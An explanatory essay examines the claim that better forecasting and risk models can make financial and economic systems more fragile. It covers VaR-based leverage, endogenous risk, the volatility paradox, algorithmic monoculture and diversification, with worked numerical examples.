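# When better models of a system make that system more fragile

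## What the claim says and how it could be wrong

Some economists argue that a better model can make a system more fragile, because people who trust the model take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A model here is any formal procedure, from a risk formula to an AI system, that turns data into a forecast, a risk estimate or a decision. Banks, power companies and governments rely on such models to judge how much risk they run. "Better" means only that, under ordinary conditions, the new model is more accurate than the one it replaces, draws on more data or reacts faster.

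Suppose a baker keeps ten days' worth of flour because she can't predict how much bread she will sell. She buys software that forecasts her sales well, so she cuts her supply to two days. This ties up less money, and for years the shop runs more smoothly. Then a flood closes the road for a week. She runs out of flour on the third day, even though the sales forecasts were still accurate, whereas her old supply would have lasted the week.

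The general claim has four steps:

1. A model of some system really improves.
2. The people who rely on it take on more exposure, cut their buffers or copy one another.
3. Calm results follow, and these confirm their confidence.
4. A large shock does more damage than it would have done under the older model.

A buffer is spare capital, stock, capacity or time kept to absorb a shock. The baker's buffer was flour, while a financial firm's is mostly its owners' own capital. Leverage, which is total assets divided by own capital, measures how thin that buffer is. A fund with $100 million of assets and $10 million of its own money has a leverage of 10, so a 1% fall in the assets costs it 10% of that money. Many banks size their positions with a model called value at risk, or VaR, which estimates the loss that a portfolio will not exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. A lower estimate lets a bank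 borrow more on the same capital, but VaR doesn't measure how large the loss could be on the hundredth day.

Copying creates a different weakness called crowding, in which many actors hold similar positions, so one actor's sales cause losses for the rest. Crowding can result from a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. The losses depend on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. A market with plenty of liquidity for one seller may have very little for fifty selling at once.

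### Volatility and fragility

Volatility is how much a system varies from day to day. Fragility is how much damage it suffers from a large shock. One can fall while the other rises. *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023) studied American manufacturers that adopted just-in-time production, which replaces large stocks of materials with small, frequent orders. Adopters held about 13% less inventory relative to sales. Their sales growth was 17% less volatile than that of other firms, and their employment growth was 23% less volatile. But when bad weather struck their suppliers, adopters' sales fell about 9% more sharply than those of other firms. Ortiz does not attribute the gains entirely to just-in-time production, since well-run firms may be the ones that choose it. Just-in-time is also a way of ordering materials rather than a model, so the study is evidence about the effects of thin buffers more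 than about forecasting.

Something similar can happen in markets. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which banks with ample capital absorb shocks, and prices vary less than outside news alone would make them vary. When losses reduce that capital, VaR limits force the same banks to sell, and volatility rises far above the level the news would justify. A long record of quiet prices is therefore weak evidence of how the market would behave after a large loss.

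### Risk from outside and risk from within

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish shocks that arrive from outside a system from shocks that the system itself generates or amplifies. They call the second kind endogenous risk. It appears wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. A weather forecaster faces only outside risk, because the forecast does not affect the rain. The same is true of a roulette player, but a poker player faces opponents who respond. Danielsson and Shin argue that ordinary risk management treats markets as roulette. They think this does little harm while traders hold varied opinions and positions, but fails when most traders agree. Reflexivity is the wider loop in which beliefs about a system change behaviour and the behaviour changes the system.

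Their best-known illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently within moments of opening in June 2000 and was then closed for more than 18 months. As the deck moved, people shifted their weight to keep their balance, which pushed the deck further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, but ten more made it grow sharply.

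*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence from this and other swaying bridges and concluded that walking in step was a result of the sway, not its cause as Danielsson and Shin had thought. On average, each walker adds a little energy to the sway while stepping at his or her own pace. If the bridge's own damping is *c*₀ and each walker changes it by an average amount *σ*, which is negative, then the total damping with *N* walkers is *c*₀ + *Nσ*, and the sway starts to grow by itself once *N* passes −*c*₀/*σ*. This matters for step two of the claim because it means that amplification does not require copying. People who have never seen one another's models can produce it if they all respond to the same movement. The damping *c*₀ acts as a buffer, so halving it would halve the number of people needed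 to start the sway.

In the model economy of *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2011), calmer outside conditions lead financial firms to borrow more, and sudden spikes in volatility become more likely. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox. It supports the later steps of the claim but not the first, because outside conditions in the model really do become calmer, and nobody learns to measure them better.

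### Four other explanations for the same crash

A crash that follows the arrival of a new model may have nothing to do with the improvement.

Those who lost the money tend to blame bad luck. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, attributed a fund's losses to "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation, or sigma, measures the typical size of day-to-day variation. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such losses would be if they followed the bell curve. A five-sigma loss would occur about once in 14,000 years, and a 25-sigma loss once in roughly 10¹³⁵ years.

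In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb makes the same point with Bayes' rule. He was responding to partners at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, who called its 1998 collapse a ten-sigma event. Suppose a trader starts with odds of a million to one that the bell curve is right, and that under the only alternative a ten-sigma day comes once in a million days. After one such day, the odds are more than 100 billion to one against the bell curve. A loss that is nearly impossible under a model is therefore evidence against the model. Luck is a serious explanation only where someone can measure the shock separately from the system's reaction to it, as with the depth of a flood.

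The remaining possibility is that the model was simply bad. Losses of many standard deviations don't settle this, because they only show how the model did on extreme days. A model can describe ordinary days better than its predecessor and be just as wrong about the worst ones. Any extra damage must then come from how people used it. If the model was no better on ordinary days either, step one of the claim fails and the crash was simply the result of error.

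Bankers' pay and government guarantees can also encourage reckless positions, whatever a model shows. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, warned before the financial crisis that financial managers had incentives to take excessive risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, explain that bonuses reward bank traders for bets that make a little in most years and lose heavily in a few, while deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue give lenders less reason to object. They also found that American banks with the heaviest extreme losses in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade. Because the weakness lasted so long after a crisis, it looks more like a result of a bank's culture than of trust in any particular formula.

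Leverage alone may explain the fragility, and this rival explanation is the hardest to separate from the claim. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, simulated a market in which every fund knows an asset's true value and buys when the price falls below it. Nobody's model improves. Without borrowing, price changes stay close to the bell curve. When the funds may hold ten times their own capital, price changes bunch more tightly around zero, but large falls become far more common. Among these large falls, one twice as large is only about six times rarer. Margin calls are the cause. When collateral loses value, lenders demand repayment, and funds that were buying have to sell while the price is already dropping. Ordinary random shocks set off these crashes. In a newer simulation, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026),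 leverage also causes extreme price moves, but only where traders' sense of the asset's true value only weakly influences the price.

Higher leverage is also one of the responses in step two of the claim, but a real case supports the claim only if a better model was part of the reason leverage rose. Leverage can also rise through competition. In the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, funds that borrow more earn more in good times and attract more investors, so average leverage gradually increases.

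### Three questions for each case

A case fits the claim only if the model improved, behaviour changed because of the improvement, and the tail loss, meaning the loss in the rare worst cases, was larger as a result.

The model improved if it outperformed its predecessor on ordinary days before the crash. Performance during the crash can't settle this, because almost any model looks bad then.

Claims that behaviour has changed need direct evidence, as the history of anti-lock brakes shows. A German study, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested the idea that these brakes would fail to reduce accidents because drivers would become less careful. The British laboratory TRL later reported more accidents among older drivers of cars with such brakes. Less careful driving could explain this, but TRL also suggested that younger men may be physically better able to use the brakes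 as intended, which would not involve any extra recklessness. The evidence from banking is more direct. Cebenoyan and Strahan (2001), in *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks*, found that banks which both bought and sold loans to manage their risks held less capital than other banks and made more risky loans.

How much extra risk people take in response also matters. Cebenoyan and Strahan concluded that more sophisticated risk management would probably increase lending without making banks safer, so the extra risk roughly offset the benefit. The claim goes further than this, holding that a large enough shock leaves people worse off than if the improvement had never come, even if they are better off the rest of the time.

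Showing that requires a comparison with a world that kept the older model, and no such world exists. As a substitute, Ortiz estimated two versions of the American economy, one with the lean inventory habits of 1990 to 2019 and one with the habits of the 1970s and 1980s. A disruption to ordering cut output by 2.2% in the lean economy and by about 1.7 percentage points less in the older one. When Ortiz added a rise in the cost of materials, the gap narrowed to about one percentage point. The lean economy was still richer in normal times, with profits 8.8% higher, so a system can be worth having even if it is more fragile.

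Thurner and colleagues tested something closer to the claim by comparing two versions of a simulated market. In one, banks cap leverage at a fixed level. In the other, banks track recent volatility and lower the cap when volatility rises. The second rule is a better model by the definition above because it uses more data and reacts faster, but it produced more defaults when the maximum leverage was between 7 and 15. Its cap never exceeded the fixed one, so looser limits cannot explain the difference. The extra defaults happened because all the banks tightened at once, which forced the funds to sell together. Because the traders are simulated and follow simple rules, the result shows only that the effect is possible.

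Ellul and Yerramilli scored 72 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Those with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller losses on their worst stock-market days in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. They say this casts doubt on the idea that a "hundred year flood" struck all banks alike. It also counts against the idea that better risk management generally makes banks more fragile. However, the score reflects the standing of a bank's risk officers, not the accuracy of their models. It also covers each bank separately, and in the simulated market a rule that would have been prudent for one lender caused more defaults once every lender adopted it.

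## Theory: how lower measured risk leads to more borrowing

A short formula gives the amount a bank can borrow under a VaR limit. Let *A* be the bank's assets, *E* its own capital and *v* its VaR per dollar of assets, so the VaR of the whole bank is *vA*. If the bank holds just enough capital to cover that loss, then *E* = *vA*, and its leverage is

*A*/*E* = 1/*v*

*Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) uses this rule to explain why banks' leverage rises in booms, when measured risk is low, and falls in downturns.

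Suppose two banks each have capital of 100. Bank A estimates its VaR at 5% of its assets, and Bank B estimates its VaR at 2.5%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage (1/VaR) | 20 | 40 |
| Assets | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Debt | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| Capital after a 1% price fall | 80 | 60 |
| Assets that this capital supports | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Sales needed | 380 | 1,560 |
| Capital after a 3% price fall | 40 | −20 |

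When prices fall by 1%, Bank A's assets shrink to 1,980 but it still owes 1,900, so its capital drops to 80. At a leverage of 20, that supports only 1,600 of assets, so the bank has to sell 380 and repay debt with the proceeds. Bank B has to sell 1,560, about four times as much, although it started with only twice Bank A's assets. The sale needed after a price fall of *x* is *xL*(*L* − 1)*E*, where *L* is leverage and *E* is capital before the fall, so it grows roughly with the square of leverage. If prices fall by 3% instead, Bank A loses 60% of its capital and Bank B goes bankrupt.

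These calculations assume that the VaR estimates stay the same. If the 1% fall led Bank B to raise its estimate to 5%, its remaining capital of 60 would support only 1,200 of assets. It would then have to sell 2,760, or 70% of what it owned.

The rule also works in the other direction. *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (2026) describes a bank with assets of 100, capital of 10 and a target leverage of 10. A 1% rise in the value of its assets lifts its capital to 11 and lowers its leverage to about 9.2, so the bank borrows to buy more assets, and its purchases push their price up again.

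If both VaR estimates are right, the two banks have the same small chance of losing all their capital, because the rule fixes that chance and lets leverage vary. But Bank B has used its lower VaR to borrow more, so it has to sell far more after a modest fall in asset prices, and its sales hurt everyone else who owns the same assets.

### How closely banks follow the rule

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested the rule on large American banks. Across the eight biggest, VaR per dollar of assets rose during the financial crisis by more than five standard deviations, measured on pre-2007 data. Yet the ratio of total VaR to capital barely changed, because the banks cut their leverage sharply in the second half of 2008.

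At the five largest investment banks, leverage responded less to measured risk over the whole period than the rule predicts. If leverage equalled 1/VaR, a 1% fall in VaR would go with a 1% rise in leverage, but Adrian and Shin estimated a rise of between 0.38% and 0.48%. On those figures, halving measured risk goes with 30% to 40% more leverage, rather than twice as much. During the crisis, yearly changes in VaR and leverage came close to one for one, so the rule describes the fall in leverage better than the earlier rise.

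*Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) reports a similar pattern at the British bank Barclays. From 1992 to 2010, debt funded almost all the growth in the bank's assets, while its risk-weighted assets, a total in which supposedly safer assets count for less, barely changed. The paper concludes that measured risk fell during upswings. However, a bank that bought assets with low official risk weights would show the same pattern even if nobody had revised a risk estimate.

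Lenders may impose something like the VaR rule even where regulators don't. In Adrian and Shin's theory, a bank can choose poor assets that return less on average but offer a larger chance of a big gain. The owners keep the gains while the lenders bear the worst losses, so poor assets become more tempting as the bank's debt grows. Lenders therefore cap leverage at the highest level at which the bank still prefers sound assets. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, this cap keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, as the VaR rule does.

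### Risk as a fixed point

The example of Banks A and B takes the price fall as given. The 2011 model by Danielsson and colleagues adds the effect of the banks' own trades. Banks in the model care only about expected profit, not risk, and hold as much of the asset as their VaR limit allows, so they cut their holdings in bad times only because of that limit. They trade with value investors, such as pension funds, who buy more as the price falls below what they think the asset is worth.

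The banks decide how much to hold based on how volatile they expect prices to be, but their trading also affects that volatility. Danielsson and colleagues therefore describe risk as the fixed point of the map from perceived to actual risk, meaning a level of risk that the banks bring about by expecting it. Suppose that outside news alone would give a volatility of 10% a year, and that the banks' reactions add half of whatever volatility they expect. If they expect 10%, actual volatility will be 15%. If they then expect 15%, it will be 17.5%. As they keep updating their expectations, volatility approaches 20%, the level at which expected and actual volatility match.

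In the full model, the strength of the reaction depends on the banks' total capital, *V*. Volatility, *σ*, solves the equation

*σ* = *s* + (*V*/*a*)(*σ* + *V* d*σ*/d*V*)

Here *s* is the volatility that outside news alone would cause, and *a* is larger when value investors trade more readily or the VaR limit is stricter. The first *σ* in the brackets reflects the banks' gains and losses. Good news adds to their capital, so they buy and push the price up further, while bad news makes them sell. The other term reflects how expected volatility changes as the banks gain or lose capital.

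The feedback raises volatility most when banks have a moderate amount of capital. Banks with almost no capital are too small to move prices, so volatility stays close to *s*, while banks with plenty absorb shocks and bring volatility below *s*. In one numerical example, outside news alone gives a volatility of 45%, and the feedback raises it to a peak of about 67%. Changing the other quantities moves the peak to a different level of capital, but in this version of the model the peak is always about one and a half times *s*.

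With several assets, the same loop makes the prices of otherwise unrelated assets move together. Banks that lose money on one asset sell the others too, so spreading money across unrelated assets protects banks least when they are losing money. Danielsson and colleagues simulated a market with and without banks that face risk limits, using the same series of outside shocks. Prices rose further and then crashed further when the banks were present.

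The amplification occurs even though the banks in the model always forecast volatility correctly. But because the forecasts never vary in accuracy, the model doesn't show whether better forecasts would make the amplification stronger or weaker.

Banks estimate volatility largely from past prices. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014) simulates banks that do this. When prices are calm, the banks' volatility estimates fall, leverage and share prices rise slowly, and then both collapse. In *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015), simulated banks that average the past two years of volatility produce cycles of 10 to 15 years, even without random shocks. The paper suggests that Basel II, a set of international rules that tied bank capital to measured risk, might have caused the financial crisis, and that the housing collapse might only have triggered it. That goes well beyond the evidence,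 because a simulated cycle of realistic length can have a different cause from the real one.

### The volatility paradox

Brunnermeier and Sannikov reach a related result without any VaR limit. The borrowers in their model are "experts", who represent both productive businesses and the financial firms that fund them. Households can also own productive assets but produce less with them, so they lend to the experts. The experts can raise money only as debt, so they bear the losses. They are also less patient than households, so once they have enough wealth of their own to feel safe, they spend any further profits.

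The experts' wealth is the economy's buffer, and its size depends on outside risk. When that risk falls, experts feel safe with a smaller buffer, and leverage rises solely because they choose to spend profits sooner and pay for more of their assets with debt.

Experts can recover from a small loss by spending less, with little effect on prices, but a large loss forces them to sell assets to households, who pay less because they use the assets less productively. The lower price reduces the wealth of other experts, who then sell too. If each fall in prices causes another that is *φ* times as large, the total fall is 1/(1 − *φ*) times the first one. The total is twice the first fall when *φ* = 0.5 and ten times when *φ* = 0.9.

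Brunnermeier and Sannikov calculated what happens as outside risk shrinks:

| Outside risk | Highest risk created inside the system | Share of time in crisis | Average time from normal conditions to a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 14.2% | 24.2 |
| 1% | 6.51% | 3.4% | 26.4 |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.1% | 3.1 |

A crisis here means any period when households hold some of the productive assets, and the last column is in the model's own units of time. Cutting outside risk to a hundredth barely changes the worst turbulence. The share of time in crisis drops at first and then stays near 3%. Crises arrive much sooner in the last row than in the row above it, but the share of time in crisis hardly changes, which implies that they also end sooner. On these figures, lower outside risk is still better, but the system is far less safe than that low risk would suggest.

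In the model, crises persist because nobody can be sure of a recovery. The price might keep falling until it reaches what households would pay if they owned everything, so buyers demand a large discount even after a small shock. The severity of a crisis therefore depends much more on the gap between the assets' value to experts and their value to households than on outside risk.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov also studied better risk sharing, which resembles an improved risk tool more closely than calm conditions do. In this version of their model, each expert also faces losses that affect no one else. When a borrower defaults, lenders pay to check that the loss is real and pass this cost on to borrowers. If experts insure one another, for instance through credit derivatives, the cost disappears and they borrow more. In an example with outside risk of 5%, the experts' share of all wealth in normal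 times falls from 71% to 33%, so their leverage rises from 1.4 to 3. Each expert is safer from individual losses, but together they have less capital to absorb a shock that hits everyone, so crises become more frequent.

*Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* (Mendo, 2020) distinguishes ordinary fluctuations from panics. In its model, a panic can bankrupt the experts only if selling all their assets to households would not raise enough to repay their debts. When external shocks become smaller, experts borrow more. This magnifies each shock, but not by enough to outweigh their smaller size, so ordinary business cycles become smoother or stay the same. Asset prices rise along with debt, and because higher prices have further to fall, the economy becomes more exposed to a panic. The result supports the distinction between volatility and fragility, but contradicts the idea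 that calm makes ordinary fluctuations worse.

The economist Hyman Minsky had made a similar argument in words decades earlier. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) divides borrowers into three groups. "Hedge" borrowers can pay both interest and principal out of income. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but have to renew the loan, and "Ponzi" borrowers must sell assets or borrow more just to pay the interest. Minsky argues that over a long period of prosperity, the economy shifts from hedge borrowers towards the other two groups. If the authorities then tighten credit to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers and try to sell their assets, and the value of those assets is likely to collapse.

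In Minsky's account, good profits and bankers' eagerness to invent new kinds of debt are enough to increase borrowing, even without an outside shock or a formula for measuring risk. This makes it harder to blame a risk model for any particular boom, since debt might have grown without the model.

### What the theory assumes

The 1/VaR rule applies only to a bank that is at its limit. A bank with spare capital doesn't have to sell when its VaR rises, and it may choose not to borrow when its VaR falls. Regulators can also require more capital than VaR, as Basel II did by setting the requirement for market risk at three times VaR. This lowers maximum leverage to 1/(3*v*). Bank A could then hold assets of about 667 and Bank B about 1,333, and in a 3% fall they would lose 20% and 40% of their capital. Neither would fail, but halving VaR would still double what a bank could hold. Where a flat cap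 on leverage is the tighter limit, changes in VaR don't affect how much a bank can borrow. However, the experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model face no such limit and still borrow more in calm conditions.

A VaR rule can also dampen shocks. Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, models banks whose leverage depends on how a shock affects expected defaults, the demand for credit and the banks' own capital. Depending on the type of shock, the rule can make leverage rise in bad times and fall in good ones, which reduces the shock's effect on lending and investment. Adrian and Shin's data suggest that the usual amplifying effect prevailed in 2008.

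The theory also depends on forced sales moving prices. If buyers would take 1,560 of assets from Bank B at the current price, the sale would harm nobody else. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) measured how much this matters in a simulated market where traders' views of an asset's true value only weakly influenced its price. A price move twice as large was about 90 times rarer at the lowest leverage, but only about five times rarer at the highest. Where those views strongly influenced the price, prices recovered even after a large forced sale from outside. A review, *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), describes a simulation by Poledna and colleagues with a similar threshold, in which two policies meant to control credit risk made the system more stable at low leverage and less stable at high leverage.

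A more basic objection is that these theories are about calmer conditions, not better models. Under the 1/VaR rule, a bank adjusts its borrowing when its VaR estimate changes, whatever caused the change. But a better model can raise or lower the estimate. If the old model understated risk, the better one raises VaR and the bank has to borrow less.

Suppose, however, that the old model was too cautious. An asset's true VaR has always been 2.5%, but a bank estimated it at 5% and held assets of 2,000 on capital of 100. A more accurate model lowers the estimate to 2.5%, and the bank doubles its assets to 4,000. A 3% fall is as likely as before, but the bank would once have lost 60% of its capital and now goes bankrupt. In this respect a better model is more dangerous than a real drop in risk, which would have made the 3% fall rarer. This may be common, because prudent banks add a margin for error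 when they distrust their estimates, and a more precise model gives them a reason to shrink it. None of these theories shows how often improvements in real models have lowered the estimates that banks use.

More borrowing may be worthwhile even where it leads to worse crises, because debt lets experts hold more assets, which they use more productively than households do. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's numerical experiments, crude caps on leverage often reduced welfare because they also restricted experts in downturns, when households already held too many of the assets. Tight limits on payouts made crises rarer but more severe. Mendo found that a cap based on measured risk balanced output and stability better than a constant cap, which slowed recovery after deep recessions. In the simulation by Thurner and colleagues, by contrast, a cap based on measured risk could cause more defaults.

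Banks may be willing to borrow even when the trade is bad for everyone else. Each expert in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model is too small to move prices, so none has a reason to count the harm that their combined sales do to others. Workers and businesses outside the financial system may also be harmed. Brunnermeier and Sannikov conclude that better risk-sharing tools always raise welfare if regulators also get experts to keep adequate buffers, so they do not recommend giving up the tools.

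## Theory: what happens when everyone relies on the same accurate model

A crowd's average guess is usually better than a typical member's guess, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone switches to the same accurate model, each person guesses better but fewer of the mistakes cancel, so the average guess can become more or less accurate.

### The errors that averaging cannot remove

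Suppose *N* investors each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance *σ*² (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two investors have correlation *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average error is the sum of the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

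[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²]/*N*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The term (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* comes from mistakes unique to each investor, and it shrinks as the group grows. The term *ρσ*² comes from mistakes that the investors share. It doesn't contain *N*, because adding more investors who make the same mistakes doesn't average them out.

Now suppose a new model cuts each investor's error variance by 40%, from 1.0 to 0.6, but raises the correlation between investors' errors from 0.2 to 0.5. Each investor is more accurate, yet the variance that averaging can't remove rises from 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

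| Number of investors | Variance of average error, old models | Variance of average error, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The new model helps groups of fewer than five and harms larger ones. The effect is larger for extreme errors. If errors are normally distributed, a very large group's average error exceeds 1.5 about eight times as often with the new model.

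If the correlation between errors rises less, the gain in individual accuracy outweighs it. With a correlation of 0.3, the shared part of the error variance is only 0.18, and groups of every size are more accurate with the new model. A large enough gain in accuracy can even make up for complete uniformity. If every investor used the same model with an error variance of 0.15, the group would be more accurate than a group of any size using the old models.

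Shared errors matter most where they combine into a single outcome, such as a share price. If a hundred doctors adopt the same, more accurate model, the expected number of wrong diagnoses depends only on how accurate each doctor is. Patients are better off on average, although the mistakes come in clusters.

Errors often become correlated because models learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies models that are accurate overall but all fail on the same case. If the failures come from random choices made during training, retraining on the same data can produce models that fail on different cases, but this doesn't help if the data has a gap. Suppose 1% of borrowers belong to an unusual but creditworthy group, and several banks train their models on the same 100 past loans. The chance that those loans include nobody from the group is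 37%, and every bank may then reject the group's members. With 500 loans, the chance falls below 1%. Researchers can estimate the error correlation *ρ* wherever the right answers eventually become known, as on Metaculus, the forecasting site that supplied the questions for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

### Two firms and a shared ranking

A shared model can also lead to worse decisions when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a simple hiring market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor is more accurate, but it sells both firms the same list, whereas the two recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available.

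For example, suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the vendor, so a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the vendor does so 60% of the time. On average, a firm's hire is then worth:

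| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm does better with the vendor whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose the vendor and get 61.8 each, although they would have got 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that hires second is worse off. When both firms switch to the vendor, the average value of the first hire rises from 71.4 to 73.6, but that of the second hire falls from 52.7 to 50. The first firm has already hired the top candidate on the vendor's list, so the second has to take the runner-up. Its own recruiter would have judged the candidates separately and might have found a good one whom the first firm had overlooked.

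Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list is better, on average, than the runner-up on the same list.
- A firm that hires second does better if its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

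The proof starts with a vendor that is only as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses this vendor, the other prefers its own recruiter, because an independent opinion is useful. As the vendor improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which the other firm does equally well with the vendor or its own recruiter. But a firm with a recruiter does worse against a rival that uses this more accurate vendor than against one that uses a recruiter, so both firms would be better off if neither used the vendor. If the vendor then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it, and both end up worse off than if they had used their own recruiters.

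The trap may exist only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example above, the vendor must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate vendor makes both firms better off. The losses can also be small. In one case with three candidates and bell-curve errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing lowered the total value of the hires by about 4%. In a case with three firms, sharing lowered the average value of a hire from 0.552 to 0.551.

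The trap does not arise with some kinds of error. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of rankings, a firm gains nothing from an independent opinion. In one test with 15 candidates, a firm could do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

The result concerns average quality rather than crashes. Unlike the general claim, it implies that quality falls on ordinary days. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could be hard to notice because it involves no dramatic failure.

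### How bad the average can get

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that this loss is limited for any number of firms and rankings. In any stable outcome, where no firm can gain by changing its ranking while the others keep theirs, the hires are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of rankings.

The stable outcome achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Some of the people whom firms would hire under the best choice of rankings go to firms that hire earlier in the stable outcome. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the stable outcome already includes that half. Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available to firms that switch to their best-case rankings. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

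The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate the second condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases with harmful hires in which sharing a ranking changes the total value of the hires from positive to negative.

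Kleinberg and colleagues see their result as reassuring, although a guarantee of half still allows a large loss. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so a market could meet it and still have occasional years in which every firm makes the same disastrous choice.

### One model that pools everyone's information

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, offer a stronger defence of shared models. They accept that many separate models can do better than one shared model of similar quality, but point out that a shared model can also combine the separate ones. In their simulation of firms choosing from 1,000 candidates, the firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates, which brings all the available information to every decision. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse again when they all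 relied on a single ordinary estimate.

By the variance formula, if ten of the old models each have an error variance of 1.0 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, a model that averages them has an error variance of 0.28. If ten investors who each used a different one of these models all switch to the combined model, each investor's error variance falls from 1.0 to 0.28, while the variance of their average error stays at 0.28.

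The judgments that a shared model replaces may also not be independent. Human recruiters already share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and separate algorithms often learn from similar data. The more their errors overlap, the less a group loses by adopting one model.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that people who share a model may stop experimenting. Suppose everyone chooses whichever option has the best record so far. If the option that is actually best has an unlucky start, people who share one record may all abandon it and never learn their mistake. Groups with separate records make separate mistakes, so at least one group is more likely to keep trying the best option. In simulations, the groups' combined records were more likely to identify the best option when there were more separate groups.

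Hiring forces some experimentation, because two firms can't employ the same person. Separate models still did better than an ordinary shared one in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations. A shared model that pooled all the firms' initial information chose better candidates than either, but pooling may be impractical, because there is little point in building an algorithm if it requires asking every hiring manager for an opinion.

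This defence is also about average quality. Ten investors with separate models will often disagree, so some may be willing to buy when others have to sell. Ten who share a combined model are likely to hold similar positions and may all have to sell at once, as many quantitative funds did in August 2007. The market can then have fewer buyers in a crisis, even if the shared estimate is as good as the old average.

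### Banks that become alike

Diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes banks more likely to fail together (Wagner, 2010, *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*).

Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out a version of the argument with two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset is equally likely to end up with any value between 0 and *s*, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than *d*. If each bank holds a different asset, it fails with probability *d*/*s*, and both fail with probability (*d*/*s*)². If each holds half of both assets, the banks are identical, so they always survive or fail together. They fail with probability 2(*d*/*s*)², as long as *d* is no more than half of *s*. When *d* is a tenth of *s*, the chances are:

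| | One asset each | Half of both assets each |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 2% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2% |

Diversifying makes each bank one-fifth as likely to fail but makes a joint failure twice as likely. Suppose *s* is 100 and *d* is 10, and the two assets turn out to be worth 2 and 15. If each bank holds one asset, only the bank with the asset worth 2 fails. If both banks diversify, each holds assets worth 8.5, which is less than *d*, so both fail.

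A joint failure can cost far more than the failure of one bank, because no healthy bank remains to buy the failed banks' loans, so they go to outsiders, who pay less. In this example, diversification is still better on average unless a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single failure. Wagner concludes that if a joint failure brings extra costs, banks should not diversify fully, and the best amount may be very small.

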